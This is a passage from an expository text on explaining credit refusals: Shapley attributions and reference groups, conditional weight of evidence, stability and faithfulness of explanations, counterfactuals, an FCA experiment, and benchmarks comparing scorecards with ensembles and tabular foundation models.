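Suppose the tree model with log odds of −3, −2 and 0 splits utilisation at 50%. The refused applicant has a utilisation of 80% and one missed payment. Two approved applicants, both with log odds of −3, have no missed payments and utilisations of 40% and 10%.

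| Reference's utilisation | Split that the line crosses first | Utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Utilisation | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | Missed payment | 3.0 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives utilisation 2.0 and the missed payment 1.0 against either reference. Generalized integrated gradients use only one order, which depends on how far the reference is from each threshold. This order is also somewhat artificial here, since it depends on when the applicant has half a missed payment.

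### Comparing refused applicants with approved ones

Nair's team tested their method on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten inputs, using a neural network with monotone constraints. The imaginary lender refused anyone with a default probability above 25%. The team built the reference from the 75th percentile of every input, which gave it a default probability of 1.6%.

One refused applicant had a default probability of 29.4%. The age of her oldest credit account accounted for 59.5% of the gap, and recent credit inquiries for 31.2%. A second refused applicant had a default probability of 85.8% and a history of late payments, which the data recorded in three overlapping ways. Those three inputs accounted for 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the gap, and credit age for 26.5% (small negative contributions bring the total to 100%). A notice listing four reasons would have used three of them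 on late payments. When Nair and colleagues treated the three inputs as one block, late payments accounted for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%. The block contributed 4.48 in log odds, while the separate contributions added up to 4.55, so a lender has to group the inputs before calculating their combined contribution.

The choice of reference is a weakness in this example. The first applicant's log odds were only 0.22 above the cutoff, but the method divided a gap of 3.24 among the factors. More than nine tenths of that gap was the difference between someone who would barely be approved and someone with an excellent record. A comparison with people near the cutoff might give the same reasons, but we can't tell from this example.

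They also object to models whose scores change in steps, including binned scorecards, because they see no way to justify refusing an applicant whose record is almost identical to an approved one. The attribution would correctly name the input that crossed the split, so the problem lies in the model.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of approved applicants for comparison matters. They simulated credit bureau records with a known true risk for every applicant, trained a boosted tree model, and refused the riskiest 20%. The inputs formed six blocks: revolving credit, delinquency (late payments), file age, recent credit seeking, instalment debt and public records such as court judgments. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had passed by no more than 0.3 in log odds. One method drew the 50 at random, and the other picked the people who shared the most leaves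 with the applicant in the model's trees and were therefore most similar in the ways the model uses.

The average gap was 1.48. When refused applicants were compared with the random group, delinquency was the leading reason for 57% of them and revolving credit for 26%. Comparing them with the similar group instead changed the leading reason for 32%. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%, so for these applicants the choice of comparison group mattered far more than errors in the model.

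The applicant from the first section, whose leading reason changed, had an account at least 90 days overdue and used 53% of a 30,809-dollar limit.

| | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share of group with a late account | 54% | 100% |
| Part due to revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Part due to delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Part due to file age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
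| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so her card use couldn't explain the gap between her and them. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so in that comparison late payment explained much less of the gap and her card use stood out. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large.

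The lender has to choose between the groups. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that Regulation B requires no single method for selecting reasons, so it doesn't settle the choice. The random group seems safer for a notice. The similar group matches the applicant on whatever the model relies on most, so the comparison tends to cancel out the factors that hurt her application most. A notice that named only her card use would leave out a serious delinquency that would count against her at almost any lender.

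File age counted against her by 0.40, even though her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The attribution correctly reflected a rule that Sudjianto and Burakov had built into the simulation, which made young files less risky at high utilisation. A lender that found a block with such an odd effect in a real model should check the model before sending the notice.

### Conditional weight of evidence

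An attribution explains a score, but a credit analyst may instead want to know how much a fact such as high utilisation adds to what the rest of the file already shows about the risk of default. Ordinary weight of evidence can't measure this, because it gives 85% utilisation the same value in a clean 15-year file as in a two-year file with overdue accounts.

Sudjianto and Burakov propose a *conditional* weight of evidence:

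evidence = log odds of default given the whole record − log odds given the record without the factor

In the earlier example, learning about an applicant's revolving credit raised her default probability from 10% to 20%, an increase of 0.81 in log-odds. A positive value means that this information makes her look riskier than other people whose records are otherwise the same. The comparison averages over those people's actual card use rather than assuming a zero balance.

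The values found by removing one entry at a time don't add up to a total. Suppose a file records the same late payment twice. If you remove either entry, the other still shows the payment, so both get zero evidence even though the late payment matters. Conversely, if two facts are informative only together, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so each gets full credit for it. Averaging over the orders in which entries can be added solves this, as it does for scores, and gives each duplicate half of the evidence.

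To see whether lenders could estimate conditional evidence, they tried three methods on the simulated records:

- Train one model with the factor and one without it, and subtract their log odds.
- Train a second model to predict the first model's probabilities from the remaining factors, and subtract.
- Count how often the applicant's category occurs among defaulters and non-defaulters with similar records.

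Of the two subtraction methods, the one whose second model predicts the first model's probabilities was more accurate, with typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 across the six blocks, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for training two separate models. Its second model partly copies the first one's mistakes, which then cancel in the subtraction. For revolving credit and delinquency, this method got the direction right for at least 99% of the applicants with evidence larger than 0.25. The evidence from instalment debt varied so little between applicants that an error of 0.09 was nearly as large as the variation. The first model was also very accurate, with an AUC almost equal to that of the true risk formula, and the experiments did not include a less accurate one.

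Counting similar records worked better than ordinary weight of evidence, but it had a coarser target, so the two methods' errors aren't directly comparable. For instalment debt, counting did worse than assuming the evidence was always zero.

Ordinary weight of evidence overstated the value of overlapping facts. It gave a utilisation below 20% a value of −1.71, a strong sign of safety. The true conditional value averaged −0.49 for people with established files and −0.12 for people with young ones, because the rest of the record usually already showed that they weren't under financial stress. Instalment debt looked informative on its own but added almost nothing once the analyst knew the other blocks.

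Evidence and attribution differ partly because they compare the applicant with different people. Attribution uses approved applicants, while conditional evidence uses people who share the rest of her record, whether or not they were good risks. For the applicant in the table above, the true evidence was 1.05 for revolving credit and 2.01 for delinquency, so both counted heavily against her, regardless of which ranked first in the attribution.

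Shapley values for a model's log odds also differ from evidence in using the average of the log odds, whereas evidence uses the log odds of the average probability. Suppose half of the people who share an applicant's other characteristics have log odds of default of 0 and half have log odds of 4. The average of the log odds is 2, which corresponds to a default probability of 88%. The probabilities themselves are 50% and 98.2%, and their average is 74.1%, which corresponds to log odds of 1.05. If the applicant's log odds are 4, the missing factor adds 2 when log odds are averaged and 2.95 on the evidence scale. Evidence has to be calculated from 1.05 because 74.1% is the rate at which such people default.

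The two methods agree if the model's probabilities are correct, values for absent factors are drawn from people who resemble the applicant on the known factors, the averages are taken over probabilities, and the evidence is averaged over the orders in which factors are considered. A lender that compares refused applicants with approved ones on the log-odds scale does not meet at least two of these conditions, with good reason, because its notice must explain the score.

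Conditional evidence also depends on whose records the lender has. Most lenders know the outcomes only of people they approved. If an earlier policy turned away heavy card users, approved customers with any given record use less credit than applicants with the same record, so a heavy user looks more unusual than she is. In the simulation, using only approved accounts raised the evidence for refused applicants above its true value by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency. Attributing a given model's score against given references doesn't have this problem.

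Sudjianto and Burakov then applied the methods to 9,443 of the home equity records described earlier, with an imaginary cutoff that approved half of the applicants. Delinquency was the leading reason for 39% of refusals and revolving credit for 32%. The average attributions for these blocks, 0.37 and 0.36, were close to the estimated conditional evidence of 0.30 and 0.33. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because the true evidence is unknown for real records. For instalment debt, the two subtraction methods barely agreed.

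## Whether the explanations are stable, true to the model and usable

A lender can use Shapley values to list reasons for any refusal, whatever the model. But the list may change when the lender retrains the model on the same records, it may describe the model wrongly, or it may be accurate but not help the applicant act on the refusal. Researchers can check for the first two problems using public loan data. Checking for the third requires tests with people, and the UK's financial regulator has run a large one.

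### Refitting the same model

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 gradient-boosted models on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. The models differed only in their random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. They predicted about equally well, with a KS between 41.3 and 43.6 and an AUC between 0.774 and 0.781.

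For each model, they added up the sizes of every input's Shapley values over all customers and ranked the 79 inputs by the total. They then measured how well the 100 rankings agreed with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here n is the number of inputs, m is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's total rank and the average total rank. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are random. W was 0.98, but some inputs still changed rank a lot between models.

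| Input | Rank in the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Two months behind in September | 2nd in 93, 1st in 4, 3rd in 3 |
| September bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 |
| September payment | between 3rd and 7th |
| August payment | between 4th and 9th |
| Carried a balance in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Eight months behind in April | last in all 100 |

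The ranking was stable at the top and bottom but not in the middle. The bottom was stable partly because some inputs applied to very few customers. Only two of the 30,000 customers were eight months behind in April, so the input recording this could hardly affect a total over all customers, however much it mattered to those two.

A refusal notice ranks the factors for one applicant, and Lin and Wang didn't test rankings for individual applicants. An input that ranks around 30th overall can easily be among the four main reasons for a particular applicant, and the order was least stable in the middle of the ranking. Changing the seed is also a mild test, since a lender that retrains every year on new borrowers would probably see the ranking change more.

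Lin and Wang suggest that lenders give an input with an unstable rank extra scrutiny before citing it in a refusal notice. But US lenders can't leave out a principal reason just because its rank is unstable. Averaging the attributions over many refitted models would give a steadier list, but the list would describe the average of those models, not the one that refused the applicant. A lender could solve this by making its decisions with the average of the models. Grouping related inputs, such as the six months of repayment history, should also help, because refitting can then shift weight within a group without changing the group's total much.

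### When defaults are rare

About 22% of the Taiwanese customers defaulted, and many loan portfolios have far fewer defaults. Modellers often rebalance such data by adding artificial defaulters or discarding good accounts. Lin and Wang did neither. They thought artificial records could make the Shapley values inaccurate and discarding accounts would harm the model, but they didn't measure either effect.

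Rebalancing can change the leading reason even when it doesn't change the model's coefficients. Suppose a lender has a logistic regression with a constant of −4.5, in which high utilisation adds 2.0 to the log odds of default and a missed payment adds 1.2. Among its borrowers, 40% have high utilisation and 10% have missed a payment, the two are unrelated, and about 4% default. An applicant has both. In a model without interactions, the attribution to a yes-or-no factor is its coefficient times the share of the reference group without it.

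| | All borrowers: share with factor | Attribution | Half defaulters: share with factor | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 40% | 1.20 | 60% | 0.80 |
| Missed payment | 10% | 1.08 | 17% | 1.00 |

Utilisation is the main reason for her score when the lender compares her with its real borrowers. If the lender instead compares her with a training sample in which half the people defaulted, the missed payment becomes the main reason, because high utilisation is so common among defaulters that hers no longer stands out. The lender can avoid this by using real applicants as the reference group, which interventional TreeSHAP allows.

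### Two methods, two orders

A lender's choice of explanation method can also change the order of the reasons. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) combined four boosted tree models and a neural network to predict default on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They explained the predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction.

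LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten inputs. They ordered 20 of the 28 pairs of shared inputs the same way, compared with 14 expected by chance. Only one input was in both top threes. LIME ranked outright home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. SHAP's rankings for the five component models agreed with each other much better, so the disagreement between LIME and SHAP came mainly from the methods, not the models.

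LIME and attribution methods can rank the same inputs differently because LIME estimates something like a slope near the applicant. Pratama and Tseng averaged the two sets of scores to cancel out each method's quirks, but conceded that the result was not a consensus. A US lender is better off using the attribution alone, since the rule on principal reasons calls for a comparison with other applicants.

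They also report that income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the other half, and they treat this as evidence of instability. But an attribution compares each person with an average, so income will count against people who earn less than average and in favour of people who earn more, as it would on an ordinary scorecard. The attribution would be unstable if its sign changed for the same applicant when the lender refitted the model, and they didn't test that.

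### What counts as true to the model

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model behaved for a particular person. They have many ways of measuring this, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders:

- *Comprehensiveness* removes the named factors and measures how far the score falls. A bigger fall is better.
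- *Sufficiency* keeps only the named factors and measures how much of the score is lost. A smaller loss is better.
- *Infidelity* changes the inputs in many ways and measures how badly the attributions predict the resulting changes in the score.

In the paper's example, a refused applicant has four bad factors. Late payments add 3 to her log odds of default and recent inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation add 4, but only when they occur together. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet improving her utilisation alone would lower her log odds by 4, more than improving either of the named factors.

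The first two measures give different answers about which notice is best for her. In the table, removing a factor means replacing its value with a good one.

| Notice names | Fall in log odds when these are removed | Log odds kept when only these remain | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, utilisation | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

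Late payments and utilisation score best on comprehensiveness, because fixing both would remove 7.0 of the 9.5 that her bad factors add. Late payments and inquiries score best on sufficiency, because those two raise her log odds on their own, while utilisation has no effect without the short history. The Shapley values themselves would do badly on infidelity, since the value of 2 for utilisation is half the change that fixing it would bring.

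The paper doesn't consider any of the measures wrong, because a list of reasons could mean either that the refusal depended on these factors or that they were enough to cause it, and a measure can test only one of these meanings. It rewrites eight measures in a common form and finds that they differ in which altered applications they compare with the real one, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Whoever runs the test has to justify those choices by what the explanation is for.

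For US refusal notices, the paper finds good reason to choose a reference close to the approval cutoff, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. It finds no equally good reason to prefer one way of handling joint effects. If the lender had recorded this applicant's utilisation wrongly, a notice that named late payments and inquiries would give her no reason to check it, which counts against Shapley values. Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone also fails in some cases. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice.

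A lender could run both calculations and look at the applicants for whom they disagree. Naming four reasons, as US notices often do, would solve the problem for this applicant, but not for a model with dozens of interacting inputs.

### A grade that hides prior defaults

A notice can also be faithful to the model and still mislead. In the loan data that Pratama and Tseng used, each application has a loan grade from A to G, which partly reflects the applicant's credit bureau history, and a record of whether the bureau showed an earlier default. The earlier default had one of the largest coefficients in an ordinary logistic regression. In the ensemble, the loan grade had the second-largest average attribution of the 17 inputs, and the earlier default ranked sixteenth, with about a fortieth as much.

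The ensemble relied on the grade and made little use of the separate record of defaults. Pratama and Tseng conclude that a notice built from these attributions would not mention prior defaults, although they influence the decision through the grade. They infer this from average attributions and did not examine notices for people who had defaulted before, some of whom may have larger attributions for the default record. Such omissions are still a real risk, because lenders often use one score as an input to another.

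Under Regulation B, "loan grade" would be a poor reason to give, even though the model scored it. Telling an applicant that her internal grade was low is much like saying she failed the lender's internal standards, which the rule doesn't accept as a reason. The lender should trace the grade back to whatever produced it. Suppose the grade accounts for 1.2 of an applicant's gap in log odds, and it is three steps worse than the reference applicant's, two because of an earlier default and one because of a short credit history. If each step adds the same amount, 0.8 of the gap comes from the default and 0.4 from the short history, and the lender can name both in the notice. To do this, the lender has to know how the grade works, which may be difficult if it buys the grade from another company.

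### Notices written by language models

Attributions are lists of numbers, so some developers use a language model to turn them into written explanations. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. They gave it the applicant's details and the four factors with the largest attributions, told it not to use numbers, and made its output repeatable. The four factors covered on average 72% of an applicant's total attribution, and the language model did not receive the rest.

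In the one case checked in detail, a renter aged 34 with an income of 92,000 dollars asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the ensemble put the default probability at 94%. The text listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture purpose as the reasons. According to the attributions, age, income and purpose all lowered the risk. The text omitted the main reason, the size of the loan, whose attribution was nearly three times the next largest.

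The language model apparently wrote what usually sounds risky instead of what the attributions showed. One case doesn't tell us how often this happens, and phi-2 is weak by current standards. But Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would have caught the error and are worth running with any language model. They check that every factor in the text was on the list the model received, that every stated direction matches the attribution, and that the text mentions the largest factor. If a text fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead.

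Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied enough cases to calculate rates. They had five language models write explanations for 400 people who had received unfavourable predictions, based on the three largest attributions for each person. The people came from four data sets, 100 from each, and one set contains German loan applications from the 1970s. A separate language model then extracted the claims in each explanation, and the researchers compared them with the attributions.

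| Model | Directions correct, German loans | Directions correct, all four data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

With three factors per letter and 98% accuracy, a hundred letters would still contain about six factors with the wrong direction of effect. Most errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, in which the text presents a favourable fact as a reason for the bad decision. For example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk in the German data, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way.

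These errors can affect some groups more than others even when the language model does not take group membership into account. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the main factor in German loan refusals, whatever the attributions showed. The checking account was the main factor for 57% of the men and 38% of the women, so the model's explanations named the right main factor for 90% of the men but 65% of the women.

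Other differences appeared only when the prompt revealed a person's sex, age, race or health, even though it stated that the decision model hadn't used them. When the researchers changed older German loan applicants' ages to 25 in the prompt, GPT-4o mini wrote about them more negatively. In a data set on law school admissions, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts for non-white applicants stated that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. The texts were limited to 250 words, and those with this statement covered fewer than half as many of the applicant's other facts as those without it.

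Hiding these characteristics from the language model mostly removed the differences in tone and coverage, but not those caused by plausible falsehoods. When the prompt left the characteristics out, the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups, though a sample of 100 people per data set would miss small differences. Newer models will probably make fewer errors about direction. A US notice needs only a few short phrases, so a lender can avoid the risk by keeping a fixed phrase for each factor.

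### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. A counterfactual is an application that is as close as possible to the real one but gets the other decision. To find it, a computer searches for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the model's score, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures the distance between the two applications. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. The method must be able to score applications but doesn't need the model's formula. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that most later methods look for a close application, not necessarily the closest.

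The refused applicant from the first section has to lower her log odds by 0.35. Each percentage point she cuts from utilisation lowers them by 0.015, and each thousand dollars less she borrows lowers them by 0.06. The search holds her missed payment fixed. To compare percentage points with dollars, the lender divides each change by the typical spread of that input among its applicants, which might be 25 points for utilisation.

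| Distance | Spread of loan amounts | Closest approved application |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two changes | 5,000 dollars | Utilisation 61%, loan 20,000 dollars |
| Sum of the two changes | 8,000 dollars | Utilisation 85%, loan 14,000 dollars |
| Straight-line distance | 5,000 dollars | Utilisation 70.8%, loan 17,700 dollars |

Measuring distance by adding up the changes tends to produce advice about one input, because the total is smallest when the whole change goes to the input that needs the least change to reverse the decision. Using the straight-line distance spreads the change over both inputs. All three answers are correct counterfactuals for the same person and model, and they differ only because of how the lender defines "close".

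### The objections of Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan

The best-known critique of the method is Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan's 2020 paper *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, which identifies several assumptions behind both kinds of explanation.

One assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Utilisation of 61% is not itself an action, since the applicant could reach it by paying off debt or by getting a higher limit, and these take different amounts of money and effort.

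Another assumption is that the spread of the data is a fair measure of effort. The table shows that if loan amounts vary more among the lender's other applicants, the closest application changes from one with a lower card balance to one with a smaller loan, even though neither change has become any easier for her to make.

They also point out that people need their money for other things. She could pay down her card by emptying the savings she keeps for rent, and the lender's calculation would count that as a success. They also question whether the model will stay the same. If the lender lowers its cutoff from 15% to 14% while she is paying down her card, she will reach 61% and be refused again, because she now needs 56%.

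Some of these problems have reasonable solutions. For linear models, Ustun, Spangher and Liu showed in 2019 how to limit the search to inputs that a person can change, and to possible directions of change. A lender can also define each step as something a borrower does, as suggested earlier for balances and limits. Freiesleben and colleagues cite further work on advice that still holds after a lender updates its model, though the simplest solution is for the lender to promise to honour the advice for, say, six months.

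The measure of effort is harder to choose, because the lender doesn't know how hard each change would be for her. Asking her would mean collecting more private information in order to respect her choices, a tension that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also describe. Showing her several options, or letting her enter her own values and see the result, leaves the choice to her. Barocas and colleagues are right that a lender which picks one counterfactual has a lot of power over what she learns. But a lender that picks one reference group for its principal reasons has the same power, so this is a weak argument for giving reasons instead of counterfactuals.

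A lender that promises to honour its advice can lose money, because an applicant can meet the target without becoming a safer borrower, for example by borrowing from her brother. The lender can reduce this risk by suggesting changes that probably affect repayment, such as applying for a smaller loan.

### Showing that a refusal was wrong

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines that hope and connects it to the GDPR right to contest certain automated decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are of little use for contesting a decision. Advice on how to get approved assumes that the refusal was right and the applicant should change, but someone who contests a refusal thinks that she would have repaid the loan as she was.

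Suppose she learns that the lender refused her at 62% utilisation and would have approved her at 61%. Any cutoff separates some people who are nearly alike, so objecting that such similar people should get the same decision shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near her, which might be the approval at 61%. Some sharp differences are also justified, such as the one between borrowers aged 17 and 18. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a set of conditions under which the model's decision rarely changes.

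They propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a refusal.

The simplest case is a wrong input. If the lender recorded a utilisation of 85% and the true figure is 58%, correcting it lowers the applicant's default probability from 20% to 14.3%, and she should have been approved. To find this out, she needs to see the values the lender used and test corrected ones. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly proposes a legal right to test a decision with altered inputs without seeing the inside of the model. In its example, a woman learns that a lender refused her for a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She understands the decision, but she can't check whether the lender had her data right or treated similar people the same way.

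Another kind is evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. An officer could take it into account even if the model has no input for it.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, as Lin and Wang did, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. One group is wrong about which side of the cutoff she belongs on, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should tell people this figure.

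Disagreement among models is weaker evidence that a refusal was mistaken than a wrong input is. If an applicant should be refused, the model that refused her was right, however many others would have approved her. Some models will nearly always approve applicants close to the cutoff, so a lender that reversed every such refusal would in effect loosen its cutoff. Disagreement is a better reason to send the application to a loan officer than to approve it. Lin and Wang report how the inputs' ranks changed between models, but not how many customers would have received a different decision, which would matter more to the customers.

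### What people did with four kinds of explanation

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, published an experiment on whether explanations help people spot bad decisions (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). The 8,860 participants, UK adults recruited online, each saw five invented credit applications and the decision on each one. They imagined being the applicant, accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for correct answers.

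One approval and one refusal were right, and the other three decisions were wrongful refusals. In one, the lender's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, the algorithm used only a debt collection account and ignored an income of 180,000 pounds. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of 280,000 pounds.

Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random:

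- All the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants
- The factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction
- A combination of the two, limited to the factors the algorithm used
- The combination plus the exact rule that produced the decision

The table gives the results for people who saw only the data, and the difference in percentage points for the other groups.

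| | Data | Factors | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the overlooked facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

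Far more of the people who saw how the algorithm worked could name its most important factor, and they felt more confident. But they were worse at noticing that its reasoning was bad, and those who saw the exact rule were the worst. Belton and colleagues suggest that more information may make an error harder to find, or that a rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether it makes sense.

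The size of the effect depends on what counts as an error. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if it differed from their own simplified predictions, and in both cases of bad reasoning the applicant had a very high income. Participants could get these cases right by assuming that rich people repay their debts, without learning anything about the algorithm. Those who saw only the data had little besides such assumptions to rely on, which may partly explain why they did better. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

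The result for wrong data is easier to trust because participants could check the error against the applicant's profile. More than 90% caught it with every kind of explanation. An applicant whose US notice lists only "collection account" can catch an error in the same way if she knows she never had such an account. A notice that lists "utilisation" without a figure gives her much less to check.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues more broadly that technical explanations of credit scoring often give consumers nothing they can act on, so lenders comply with the rules only formally, and that lenders should have to justify their decisions instead. The argument is based on legal analysis and experience of building such systems, not on tests with applicants. The FCA's results partly support it, because the explanations closest to what researchers produce made people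 more confident and less accurate. But none of the four explanations told people what would have changed the lender's decision (a counterfactual), so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do better with that information.

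## Whether accuracy must be traded for explanation

Many lenders and researchers believe that a lender has to choose between predicting default well and explaining its decisions. Their argument has three premises: ensembles predict default better than scorecards, nobody can explain an ensemble adequately, and models that people can read will never predict as well. The conclusion follows only if all three are true, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

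### Whether ensembles predict better

In 2015, Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit data sets in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*. They ranked the methods by their average rank on six measures, including AUC and KS. Mixed ensembles, which combine different kinds of model, took the first eleven places. The top-ranked method starts with a library of more than 1,000 fitted models and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the combination on held-out records. Random forests came 12th and logistic regression 16th.

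Complexity alone didn't improve a method's ranking. Methods that build a new ensemble for each applicant were arguably the most complicated, and they came 32nd and 41st. Of the two main versions of boosted trees, one finished just ahead of logistic regression and the other behind it. But single decision trees, which are easy to read, also ranked low, at 38th and 39th.

Ranks don't show how large the differences were. An earlier draft of the study, by Lessmann, Seow and colleagues, gives the AUCs for seven data sets.

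| Data set | Records | Logistic regression | Winning ensemble | Gain in AUC points (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 690 | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.2 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.784 | 0.801 | 1.7 |
| Benelux lender 1 | 3,123 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 2.7 |
| Benelux lender 2 | 7,190 | 0.791 | 0.814 | 2.3 |
| UK lender | 30,000 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 2.9 |
| 2010 data mining contest | 50,000 | 0.626 | 0.652 | 2.6 |
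| Give Me Some Credit contest | 150,000 | 0.693 | 0.865 | 17.2 |

Kanziga and colleagues describe the 2015 result as a consistent gain of 3 to 5 points for ensembles, but the gain was smaller on six of these seven data sets. The 17-point gap on the seventh is weak evidence for ensembles, because a single neural network reached 0.859 there. The gap more likely comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They converted categories to weight of evidence but left numbers such as utilisation as they were, whereas a lender building a scorecard would bin them.

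The newest large comparison, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), tests 33 methods on 14 credit-default data sets. It includes tabular foundation models, which didn't exist in 2015. These models train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. To score an applicant, the lender gives the model the applicant's record and a table of past borrowers with their outcomes, and the model returns a probability without further fitting. The best of these models, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for the best conventional method, CatBoost, which is a version of gradient boosting. TabPFN-3 had the highest AUC in 25 of the 70 test rounds and CatBoost in four.

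Baesens and colleagues also varied the number of records and the default rate, this time without tuning any of the models.

| Test | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 records, nine data sets | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% defaults, six data sets | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% defaults, same six data sets | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

Boosting beat logistic regression by more than five points when defaults were common and by almost nothing when records were scarce, and it did slightly worse when defaults were very rare. Logistic regression's average predicted probability was the most accurate, 0.08 percentage points from the true default rate. CatBoost's average was 1.27 points too high, and TabPFN-3's was 1.42 points too low. Recalibration can correct such errors, but a lender that switched to TabPFN-3 without recalibrating would set aside too little money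 for losses.

This comparison also gave logistic regression unbinned numeric variables, which probably understates what a good scorecard can do. Bücker and colleagues prepared their home equity scorecard carefully by hand, and the machine learning models beat it only slightly. But preparation doesn't explain every gap. Kanziga and colleagues used weight of evidence for their logistic regression, and on the Taiwanese credit card data it still scored 5.7 AUC points below their best model.

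The data sets limit what these studies can show. The 2026 benchmark still includes the German credit data from the 1970s, along with a set of 1,225 records from a 2002 textbook. The average default rate across the 14 sets is 22%, far above that of most lenders. An AUC of 0.80 measured on the 2,615 home equity records held back for testing has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, although comparing two models on the same records is more precise. When a data set had more than 99 inputs, Baesens and colleagues compressed them into at most 99 blends before fitting any model. This could have held the ensembles back, because lenders expect ensembles to do best with many inputs.

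### What a gain in AUC is worth

A lender needs to know how many loans a gain in AUC affects. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 500 would default, and the lender refuses the riskiest 2,000. If defaulters' and other applicants' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC determines how many defaulters the lender refuses.

| AUC | Defaulters refused | Default rate among the 8,000 approved |
|---|---|---|
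| 0.716 | 233 | 3.3% |
| 0.750 | 260 | 3.0% |
| 0.764 | 272 | 2.9% |
| 0.770 | 277 | 2.8% |

Moving from 0.750 to 0.764 would prevent 12 defaults. Alternatively, the lender could keep the default rate at 3.0% and approve about 250 more people, nearly all of whom would repay. Accuracy also matters to applicants, because a weaker model refuses more people who would have repaid.

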